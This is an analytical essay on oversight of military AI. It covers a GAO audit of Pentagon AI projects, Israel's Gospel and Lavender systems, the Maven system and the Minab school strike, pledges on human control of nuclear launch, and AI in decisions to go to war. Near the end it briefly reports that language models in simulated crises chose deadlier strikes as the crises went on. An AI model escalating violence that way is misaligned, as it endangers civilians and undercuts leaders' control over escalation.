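Outsiders can rarely see whether armed forces follow their policies on AI. The best-documented evidence is an American audit of how the Pentagon develops AI, but it doesn't cover the use of AI in combat. Evidence on combat use comes from accounts of two wars, Israel's in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran, mostly from anonymous officers and officials.

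### Ten projects at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, surveyed ten parts of the Department of Defense, including all the main armed services and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one use of AI. Some of these uses, such as automatic target recognition and AI agents, were close to the colonel's software. The GAO compared the answers with the six responsible AI tenets of 2021 and published its findings in *Artificial Intelligence* on 14 October 2026.

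Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. A supplier builds to the requirements, so a tenet missing from them may never affect the product. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and the other three didn't know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

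Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Careful teams should identify risks, although KJZZ reported this figure alongside the failings. The four teams that found none may have had simple, harmless tools, or they may not have looked hard. A team that hadn't looked hard would worry the colonel more than a documented risk.

Nine of the ten had set up an oversight body or begun to, but only seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. At least two therefore had a body, or had begun to set one up, but had taken no steps to establish these activities.

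The central office was doing worse. The 2022 pathway divided responsible AI into 64 lines of effort, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because its organisers were busy with guidance on generative AI and other priorities. Officials from four components told the auditors that during that gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with.

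Two complaints are directly relevant to targeting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's summary of the audit, the Marine Corps said that responsible AI tools weren't available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. Much target selection happens on classified networks, so a Marine officer might lack the tools where a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

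### The Pentagon's answer, and the limits of ten

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the shortage of staff. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too little time to hire seven people. More discouragingly, its AI officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations, including one on identifying its AI workers.

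GAO cautioned that ten projects out of at least 378 can't show how common a problem is. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers also came from people who were helping to build the systems and had some reason to present them well.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show what happened after Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force in January 2026. Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September 2026 that they feared adoption was outpacing governance. That is plausible given the empty posts, but the survey doesn't measure whether it is happening.

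The largest gap is that the auditors asked about projects rather than decisions. A system could satisfy all six tenets and still be used in a headquarters where officers approve whatever it recommends. The survey would not show how long those officers spent on each target or how many they rejected.

### Gospel and Lavender

Anonymous Israeli officers claim to have supplied those figures. Most of the allegations come from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *A mass assassination factory* (2023) describes the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack. *Lavender* (2024) describes a system that scores individuals in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

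The best evidence of how many targets the Gospel produces came before the war from a named source, Aviv Kochavi, the former head of the Israeli army. He told the Israeli outlet Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a "machine" had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. These figures establish a huge increase in output, but they do not measure how good the targets were or how carefully anyone checked them.

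The claims about Lavender are more serious and rest on the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers. They told Abraham that the system marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. They said the army allowed wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90% had been correctly linked to Hamas. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

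If 10% of all 37,000 names were wrong, the list would have included about 3,700 people with no such link. But officers said the total rose and fell with the score the army required. Lowering that score would probably bring in more mistakes, so the error rate in the sample may not apply to the list at its longest. The figures also don't show how many people on the list the army attacked.

The check on the target's sex would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it would pass every civilian man. For men, the approved list would therefore have been no more accurate than the machine's, as with the worst reviewers in the earlier invented example.

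The army disputes much of this. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own directives.

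The army's first claim is hard to reconcile with what one of its officers had said. A colonel who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told a conference at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 that the unit had used machine learning to find unknown militants by comparing people with known ones. He also said that officers made the decisions. The Guardian reported the talk after the army's denial. The talk shows that the army had tried this kind of tool, but it doesn't prove that Lavender worked as Abraham's sources say.

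The army and the officers could both be telling the truth about verification, because the army describes what its analysts must do and the officers describe what they did under pressure in the first weeks. If officers spent 20 seconds on a check, they either broke a directive that required independent checks or complied with a bad one that accepted 20 seconds as enough. Outsiders can't tell which, because Israel doesn't appear to have published its directives or anything as detailed as the American and British ones. Its public position consists mainly of press statements and short explanations of its systems. Israel attended the first REAIM summit in 2023 but did not sign the call to action.

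Twenty seconds might be enough for an officer to confirm a target if a team had already spent hours on it. Abraham's sources say that nobody had done such work on junior militants, and this is the claim that the army would most need to rebut with records.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces began their campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Planners prepared lists before the first strike and many people worked at once, so each person may have had longer than 86 seconds to check a target.

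Preparation had also become faster. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the Maven Smart System had cut staff work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating targets and ranking them by priority. The version in use included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

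Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* presents that statement alongside the press accounts of Maven. The two don't conflict, because a human can make the final decision on a list that software drew up. Cooper's assurance is about who makes the decisions, but what went wrong on the first day had more to do with what those people knew.

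### The school at Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab on 28 February. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, it had its own entrances and was walled off from the rest of the compound, and satellite images from the next year showed bright paint and a football field. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

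So the original error was an out-of-date record, and a human had spotted the problem seven years earlier. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it evidently gave no warning that stopped the strike. If that account is right, the staff would have made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. The aircraft-identification experiments didn't test this kind of error.

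According to The Free Press Journal, Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data. Under the contract, government staff were therefore responsible for checking the record, but some of them thought the software was doing it.

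Palantir later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with it told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that it would have flagged the school. The function could also worsen over-trust, because staff would have a better reason to assume that the software had checked the intelligence.

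Other safeguards had weakened. The Pentagon had cut its civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. No member of those teams reviewed the site. The White House's order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise targets.

Outdated records can cause targeting errors without AI, and have done so for a long time. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's current address. With a faster process, outdated records may cause more harm in a single day, and fewer people may have time to notice the errors.

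### What is known about AI's part

Most of the detail about Minab comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Many outlets have repeated its account, but that does not independently confirm it. The officials spoke anonymously, and some may have wanted to shift blame to software or to cuts they had opposed.

| Question | What the public evidence supports |
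|---|---|
| Did an American missile hit the school? | Yes. Weapons analysts identified Tomahawk fragments, and Iran has no Tomahawks |
| Did a US database wrongly list the site as military? | Probably. Anonymous officials say so, and satellite images show that the site had changed |
| Did US forces use Maven to prepare targets in this campaign? | Yes, according to several press accounts |
| Did staff rely on it too much? | Officials close to the inquiry say that some did |
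| Did Maven nominate the school or rank it? | Not established |
| Did Claude contribute to this strike? | Not established |
| Did AI decide on the attack by itself? | No evidence. The accounts describe a human process with AI in it |
| Would staff have caught the mistake without AI? | Unknown |

The legal position is also unsettled. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard is much lower than proof against a particular person, and the finding isn't binding. The White House criticised the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

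The Pentagon opened its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). By July members of Congress were demanding the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. The sites that relayed the story include Crust News, which is small and openly hostile (*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). If the story is accurate, the department had most of the answers to the questions in the table and chose not to share them before people voted.

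### What outsiders would need to see

A log of each decision would settle many of these arguments. It would record who or what proposed each target, the date of the newest image, what the approving officer's screen showed, and any objection. For Minab, it would show whether the officer saw an image several years old and whether the screen gave its date. For Gaza, it would show whether there was any evidence besides a Lavender score for targeting a person.

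Review times would help too, but only if they covered the whole process, because a twenty-second final check could follow two days of work or be the only time anyone spent on the target. A ministry could publish the typical time people spent on a target from nomination to approval, with separate figures for planned and urgent strikes, without revealing anything about a particular target.

Refusal rates are easier to misread, because reviewers who refuse at random can have the same rate as careful ones. Telling the two groups apart requires checking their approvals again. If an independent team rechecked 300 randomly chosen approvals from each group in the earlier invented example, it could expect to find about 11 wrong targets approved by the best reviewers and 30 approved by those who refused at random.

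Armed forces have good reasons not to publish raw logs, because an enemy could learn from them what the forces' sensors can detect and how to fool them. Inspectors with security clearances could read the logs instead and publish the totals after a delay. GAO already works with classified material, and a parliamentary committee or a military inspector general could do the same job in other countries. The inspectors would need access to the headquarters' records as well as the project office's. The October audit went no further than the project office's records.

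Investigations of single strikes are the other way to find out whether policies are followed, and the British inquiry into the Tornado shows that a government can publish useful ones. The year after the crash, Britain's defence ministry published a summary covering the battery's broad targeting criteria, its missing codes and its crew's training, even though the missile system belonged to an ally. A similarly detailed summary of the Minab inquiry could show how the school got onto the list, how long anyone looked at it, and who could have taken it off.

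## Why do policies single out the decision to launch nuclear weapons?

Most of the promises of human control so far apply to commanders or to the officials who supply their software. Nuclear launch is different because political leaders make the decision. In Britain, for example, only the prime minister can authorise a launch, according to the UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021). Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted some form of human control over nuclear weapons. Some promise only that a human will give the order, while others also mention the information the order is based on.

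### The exact words

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, collected most of these statements in a factsheet that it last reviewed in July 2026 (Arms Control Association, *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*).

| Date | Who | Key words | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy |
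| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Working paper for a treaty conference |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decisions | Statute, as a statement of policy |
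| November 2025 | China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | White paper |
| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Diplomatic statement |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Report to a treaty conference |
| 2026 | Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) | Report to a treaty conference |

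Pakistan supports the principle too, but the factsheet has no statement from Israel or North Korea.

None of these texts is a treaty. The American statute (section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025) has the most legal weight, but Congress wrote "should", so it falls short of a ban. Britain's pledge has survived a change of government. The UK Defence Journal reported that Lord Coaker, a defence minister in the Labour government, repeated it almost word for word.

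The joint paper of August 2022 covers the most, because "informing" a decision could include checking a missile warning. Congress mentioned only the execution of an order, and Biden and Xi only the decision. Biden and Xi reached their understanding after Paul Dean, an American official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promises (TechSpot, *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*).

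### Did the American promise survive June 2026?

It remained declared policy, but that month President Trump rescinded a Biden-era framework that contained a more specific rule. The framework had barred agencies from using AI to remove a human from the loop in actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The White House memorandum that replaced it does not mention nuclear weapons.

A president can't repeal a statute by memorandum, so section 1638 is still in force. The Trump administration had also repeated the promise a month earlier, in its report to the treaty conference, adding the words "in all cases". The United States doesn't appear to have publicly restated it since. The classified annex that the June memorandum ordered might contain a new ban, but outsiders can't check.

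### Russia, China and the Shenzhen summit

Russia's phrase "a decisive role" allows machines to handle other parts of the process. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discusses why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command when the United States does not. A government that fears an attack could kill its leadership has more to lose from a strict requirement for human control.

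In early November 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that China, Russia and the United States were seeking an agreement on AI in nuclear arsenals before their leaders met in Shenzhen (Kommersant, *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ*, 2026). Russia was more cautious about formal limits, according to Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*.

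The full text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* of 19 November (Xinhua, 2026) doesn't mention AI. It reaffirms that nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but sets no date for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, and Trump said only that he and Xi agreed that AI guardrails were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). So the three powers have still made no joint promise about AI and nuclear launch.

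### Eight minutes

Suppose an aide wakes a president. An AI model has classified heat in a satellite image as four missile launches from a hostile neighbour. A second program has compared the launches with recent troop movements and rated an attack "highly likely". A language model has summarised the night's intelligence in one page, leaving out a report that the neighbour was planning a missile test. Planning software offers three responses, all nuclear strikes, and the staff say she has eight minutes to choose.

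She picks the second option, and officers carry out her order. Because humans made and executed the decision, it would satisfy both the understanding between Biden and Xi and the American statute. Under the 2022 joint paper, officials would also have to ask whether classifying the heat or summarising the intelligence was "critical to informing" her. If it was, a human should have been involved at that step too, but the paper doesn't define "critical" or say how closely the human must check.

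The words "highly likely" could badly mislead her. Suppose the warning system never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years there would be about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would have roughly a 1% chance of being real. That chance would be higher in a severe crisis, when an attack is more plausible, but to judge it she would need some idea of how often false alarms and real attacks occur. Agreement between the first two programs would add little evidence if the second accepted the first one's answer.

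People have caught such errors before. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He had no authority to launch a nuclear strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, keeping a human in the loop in nuclear command has historically included people like him, who verify what the warning systems report, as well as the person who decides on launch. A promise to keep human control over only the launch order would let a government replace officers like Petrov with software.

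In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) names three of the dangers in this example: AI could shorten the time for judgement, give leaders a list of options that omits creative alternatives, and expose them to automation bias under stress. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association and favours stronger limits, but even supporters of some nuclear uses of AI want to preserve human judgement in critical decisions. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), for instance, identifies benefits in planning and predictive maintenance, which are much further removed from the president's decision to launch.

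How much AI already shapes nuclear decisions is unclear. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. Yet Paul Scharre and Michael Depp think the Pentagon is giving nuclear operations lower priority in its adoption of AI than ordinary planning and intelligence (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, War on the Rocks, 2026). Both can be true, since a command can use AI heavily for analysis and still keep it away from launch orders, but the president's trouble began with analysis.

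Unlike a rule about who decides, a change in how a government's forces operate can give that person more time. Britain said in 2021 that its patrolling submarines were at several days' notice to fire, and Kimball wants the other powers to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. If the president's forces could survive an attack and respond a day later, she could wait to see whether the four missiles were real.

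### Zala on warnings and conventional weapons

Benjamin Zala of Monash University argues in a policy brief published by Erskine that governments should assess AI risks well beyond launch orders. He distinguishes between the risk of removing humans from a decision to fire and the risk of AI misinforming the humans who remain involved, especially in early warning. The nuclear promises mostly address the first risk.

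Zala also considers strategic non-nuclear weapons, which include precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons. These can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces or the satellites that would warn of an attack, and Zala argues that they make deterrence more fragile and signals in a crisis harder to read. If AI helps to aim a conventional missile at a radar that happens to be part of a nuclear warning network, the other side may think that a nuclear attack has begun, yet no pledge about nuclear weapons would cover the strike.

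The country that fired the missile might not have nuclear weapons. Zala recommends that non-nuclear allies also assess their own weapons and intelligence. Australia, whose defence department funded the project, is one of those allies. If an Australian analyst passed an AI-generated warning to Washington, the president could receive it as an ally's judgement, with no sign that software had produced it.

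Zala would allow AI in early warning but limit what governments use its warnings for. He gives calculating evasive manoeuvres as a suitable use. A false alarm would then lead to a wasted manoeuvre rather than a retaliatory strike. The manoeuvre would still carry some risk, because an enemy that sees bombers scatter might think they are preparing to attack.

He also thinks pattern recognition could make a state more confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, which would reduce the pressure to fire early. AI could have the opposite effect if it made submarines easier to find, because many states count on their submarines to survive such a strike. Vaddi and McGuire discuss better submarine detection as a future possibility.

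### Could AI help a leader see fear?

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful about AI advice. In the same collection, they argue that it could strengthen "security dilemma sensibility", or being open to the idea that an adversary is acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused it. AI could search historical and current data for patterns that analysts miss. In the three-in-the-morning example, a good system might have shown that the neighbour moved its missiles just after the president's own forces held a large exercise.

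Wheeler and Holmes support their case with theory and with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials. These are apt choices because misreading the other side was a large part of the danger in both. But thought experiments about past crises can't show that a model would interpret a new one correctly. There are few nuclear crises to learn from, and governments try to hide their intentions. A model could also misclassify aggression as fear, and a president who trusted it too much would then respond too slowly.

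Wheeler and Holmes accept several of these limits. They warn that relying on data could depersonalise diplomacy, since leaders often build trust face to face, and they want AI to support direct communication between leaders rather than replace it.

Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University is more doubtful, arguing that AI in nuclear decisions undermines the stability that rational deterrence theory assumes. The theory depends on each side roughly predicting how the other will respond to a threat. If both sides race to build better AI for command and control, each may find the other's choices harder to predict, and over-reliance on the software could lead to miscalculation.

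Much of the disagreement arises because Wheeler and Holmes mostly consider what a good tool could do for the leaders who use it, while Zatsepina considers what happens between rivals who can't inspect each other's tools. Both could be right. A system might help a president recognise a rival leader's fear and also make that rival more afraid, since the rival knows only that she now has AI advising her.

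Zatsepina says that competition "can and will" lead to an arms race, which is a stronger claim than the public evidence supports. Scharre and Depp's account suggests that the Pentagon, at least, isn't yet racing in this area. But all five recognised nuclear powers see value in AI for early warning and decision support, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), so she may be right. Her remedies include human oversight at critical stages and data exchanges between nuclear states. The exchanges would do more to reduce mistrust between rivals than another promise that a human will order any launch.

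### Why agreement was possible

Most leaders lose little by promising to keep the launch decision in human hands. Presidents and prime ministers have no obvious wish to give up their most consequential power, and each has reason to fear that an adversary's machine could launch by mistake. The decision to launch is also rare and takes the form of an identifiable order, so a government can say who must give it. One person told the South China Morning Post that the preparatory talks for Shenzhen focused on areas where China, Russia and the United States could agree, such as AI in nuclear command (Zerkalo.az, *Китай, Россия и США обсуждают контроль над применением ИИ в ядерных арсеналах*).

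Vagueness also made agreement easier, because governments that would disagree about Petrov's job can all endorse "human control". SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or about what states mean by the phrase. Governments may be less willing to accept a detailed text. The Russian site Pravda.Ru, a weak source, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command, and that these states objected to its vague language (*Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*).

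Promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches could also make a government's threats less credible in a crisis. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes experiments in which British members of Parliament and the public found automated nuclear threats more credible. The reasoning is that a leader who can no longer stop a launch can't be bluffing. Survey responses are weak evidence of how a real cabinet would behave, but the finding gives a desperate government a motive to break the norm of human control, or to pretend that it has.

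### Do the reasons carry over?

These reasons apply poorly to the colonel's decision about the wood. Armies make thousands of such decisions, many people contribute to each, and a faster answer can bring an immediate advantage. American policy reflects this difference. SIPRI (2026) points out that the United States accepts "human control" over nuclear decisions but prefers "human judgement" for conventional force. Decisions to start a non-nuclear war are more like the decision to launch nuclear weapons, since they are rare and political leaders make them.

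Extending the nuclear promise to cover the warnings and options that precede a launch decision would be harder than making it was, because every recognised nuclear power wants AI's help there and a rival can't easily verify how a government uses its software. States can still reduce the risk of false alarms without inspecting each other's code. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China agree to notify each other before certain missile launches. Russia already has such an agreement with each of the other two, and China voluntarily warned the United States before test-firing missiles into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. If the president's neighbour had given similar notice, her staff could have matched the four launches to a planned test before waking her.

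## Which political decisions do the policies leave out?

Nuclear launch is the only decision by political leaders for which several governments have published a rule about AI. Leaders also decide whether to fight at all, what machines may do in self-defence, when to escalate and how much civilian harm to accept. These choices shape a war long before commanders make decisions in the field, but defence AI policies give much less guidance on them.

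### Where politicians appear in the texts

Some of the policies give politicians a role in supervising AI systems. British ministers may have to approve risky systems, American cabinet members must write AI policies, and French political authorities may ask the armed forces to justify a system. These provisions don't cover a minister deciding whether to act on a system's forecast. Australia's policy comes closest because it applies to AI that supports strategic decisions, but it assigns duties to the official who manages the system, not to the cabinet that reads its output.

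That judgement is based on the policies' main provisions. A full-text search for "cabinet", "parliament" or "war powers" might find more, and there might also be more in the British toolkit and the American annex that the public can't read.

International texts have a similar gap. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, write that limits on AI in decisions to go to war have "rarely even made it onto the negotiating table". They suggest this is because diplomats concentrate on weapons, advisory software seems harmless at such a distance from the strike, and governments guard their secrets and their freedom to decide on war. The 2024 Seoul blueprint went a little further than earlier texts by listing escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks and by referring to the UN Charter, which governs the resort to force.

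### The decision to begin armed action

Constitutions and conventions already determine who may send forces into action.

| Country | Who normally decides | Role of the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Only Congress can declare war. A 1973 law requires a report within 48 hours and sets a 60-day limit without authorisation, which presidents have disputed |
| Britain | Prime minister and cabinet | The Commons usually debates the action first, by convention; no law requires a vote |
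| France | President and government | Parliament must hear within three days and must approve operations longer than four months |
| Australia, Canada | Prime minister and cabinet | No vote required |
| Japan | Prime minister | The Diet must approve defensive operations, beforehand unless the case is urgent |

Suppose that three weeks before the fighting at the river, the colonel's prime minister had to decide whether to strike first, as her generals proposed. Armour was gathering across the border, and an AI model estimated a 78% chance of invasion within ten days. That figure is much harder to check than the similar-looking "85%" on the tank labels. Engineers can compare thousands of labels with real vehicles, but there have been few invasions to compare with forecasts, and each had its own causes.

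AI already contributes to such decisions indirectly, by helping to collect and analyse intelligence. Erskine and Miller also cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with American special forces, have tested systems that predict an adversary's attacks. They call more direct contributions to decisions on war "imminent and inevitable", though they accept elsewhere that this is speculation. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since the existence of a tool doesn't show that any cabinet relies on it. But if an analyst includes a forecast in a briefing, it can influence a cabinet that has never seen the software.

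### The Australian project and its four complications

Toni Erskine led a 2022–2025 project at the Australian National University on how AI could affect the resort to force. The project included Deeks's work on mistaken self-defence and Zala's on nuclear warnings. Erskine's policy report groups the problems under four headings, which the researchers call "complications".

The first is the displacement of human judgement. Governments predict each other's behaviour partly by assuming that the people on the other side feel fear, hesitate and understand signals. A government that acts on software's advice, or lets software reply for it, may not behave as its adversary expects, and the adversary may not know that anything has changed.

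Automation bias is the second, and in a cabinet room it could affect moral and legal judgements as well as factual ones. Erskine warns that leaders may treat the software as if it could bear responsibility for the decision, and that a prediction could make them falsely certain about whether a war is permissible. The prime minister may ask only whether 78% is high enough, when she should be asking whether the threat is grave and immediate enough to justify striking first.

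Senior officers may be warier than this suggests. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they generally trusted AI, but their trust depended on things like human oversight, non-lethal use and international regulation. The survey recorded attitudes, so it can't show how they would advise a president in a real crisis.

Opacity, the third complication, could weaken a war's legitimacy. A government that goes to war has to justify the decision to its citizens and to other states, and it can't do that well if nobody can explain the forecast that persuaded it. Sarah Logan, another member of the project, observes that democracies produce records of their deliberations that people can later use to hold leaders to account. British investigators examined such records after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An inquiry into the prime minister's first strike might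 find the 78% figure in the minutes but no explanation of it. Logan proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law so that investigators could still apportion responsibility when records are missing.

The last complication concerns institutions and chains of command. Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that once officials build software into their procedures, information moves differently and can bypass the people who used to review it. Officials might also allow less time for checking because the software is usually right. One person's tendency to defer to the software would then become the ministry's procedure, and a new minister couldn't correct it just by being more sceptical. The version for the Australian government says that AI might improve decision processes as well as degrade them, but the summary of this complication that Erskine submitted to the United Nations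 mentions only the harms.

Most of the project consists of reasoned predictions, understandably, since few governments would let researchers watch a cabinet decide on war. Its recommendations are more specific about the top of government than most national policies are. Davis wants people with military and intelligence expertise, rather than technicians, at the centre of the decision. Yee-Kuang Heng wants staff whose job is to challenge AI-generated analysis routinely, before a crisis starts. Erskine wants governments to state explicitly that responsibility for war remains with political and military leaders and the relevant "executive and legislative bodies". A ministry could easily publish such a statement, which would make clear that legislatures can't shift responsibility to the software either.

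### Would AI make advice on war better or worse?

Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen objects to the aim of optimising decisions about violence. He argues that fast, inflexible software that overstates its certainty makes leaders less sensitive to the tragedy of using force. In his view, they would lose wisdom as well as skill, and would probably use force less prudently. He compares optimised decisions to the "just enough, just in time" supply chains that failed during the Covid-19 pandemic because they had no slack when conditions changed. Renic thinks leaders need some inefficiency so that they can improvise when their software can't handle a crisis.

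Karina Vold of the University of Toronto is more hopeful about tools that help people think but don't act on their own. She thinks they could strengthen military leaders' advice by narrowing and ranking possible courses of action, helping officers picture a situation, and compensating for tiredness and emotion. A general who briefs the prime minister after twenty hours awake might well forget that an assumption behind his plan changed that morning, and software could remind him. Mick Ryan, a major general who contributed to the same project, thinks AI could also help armed forces learn from earlier decisions, but he expects leadership and culture to matter more than the technology.

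Vold recommends letting software narrow the options, but that is also how the colonel lost sight of a fourth course of action. If the general can see the options the software discards and why it ranked them low, he gets most of the benefit and can still object. Vold doesn't assume such tools are safe by default. She wants governments to regulate and monitor them, because a person who has come to rely on one may think less well when it changes or fails.

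Renic's prediction also needs more support. Leaders started disastrous wars long before software could speed up their decisions, so the question is whether AI makes those decisions worse. Renic proposes virtual-reality exercises to find the point at which speed stops people from reasoning ethically or overriding the system. A government could extend these exercises by giving similar groups of officials the same crisis, some with AI advice and some without, and comparing how many in each group notice a planted error.

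### Letting a machine fire back

A machine that returns fire could start a war without a cabinet decision. In one of Deeks's scenarios, which Erskine and Miller summarise, underwater drones escalate an encounter into war partly because one of them can't interpret a warning shot. Automated responses to cyber attacks raise the same problem.

Political leaders usually approve the broad rules on self-defence, and commanders apply them. Whether a weapon's response could start a war is a political question, but the American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't assign it to anyone in particular. Supervised defences against sudden attacks are exempt from its senior review, and the directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities.

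Intercepting a missile is different from attacking whoever launched it. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, so a minister has good reason to let a machine do it. A counter-attack won't stop a missile that is already in the air, and unless more are coming, it can usually wait for a human to decide. The American exemption partly reflects this difference, because it covers interception. A minister who approves a more capable system should know whether she is delegating interception or counter-attack.

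Davis would prohibit automating decisions on the resort to force. Osonde Osoba, another contributor, argues that heavy oversight could slow approval, lengthening a state's reaction time and making its threats less effective at deterring an attack. This is a fair objection to requiring a committee's permission during a crisis, but a weaker one to having a cabinet decide in peacetime what a machine may do, because that review would be finished before an attack began.

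### When to escalate

Leaders usually reserve some decisions for themselves once fighting has begun, such as whether to attack another country or a capital city. Suppose a prime minister has authorised strikes within 30 kilometres of a river. The brigade's software finds that most enemy ammunition crosses a bridge 60 kilometres away, and ranks the bridge as its top target. Her generals ask for permission to strike it, with an estimate of how many soldiers this would save. The estimate may be good, but it doesn't account for how the enemy's leaders would react, which is why she kept the decision for herself.

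Software could forecast that reaction as well, but she would have reason to be cautious about the forecast, because the language models in Drinkall's simulated crises chose deadlier strikes as the crises went on. She might also receive several forecasts. Erskine and Miller point out that the American intelligence community has 18 organisations, often rivals, and that each could build its own AI. A president might then have to choose between conflicting assessments.

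Agreement between the systems could mislead her more than disagreement. If three agencies' models put the risk of retaliation at 20%, 22% and 19% but all rely on the same intercepts, she has something closer to one estimate than three independent ones. An enemy who had planted false messages in those intercepts would have distorted all three figures at once.

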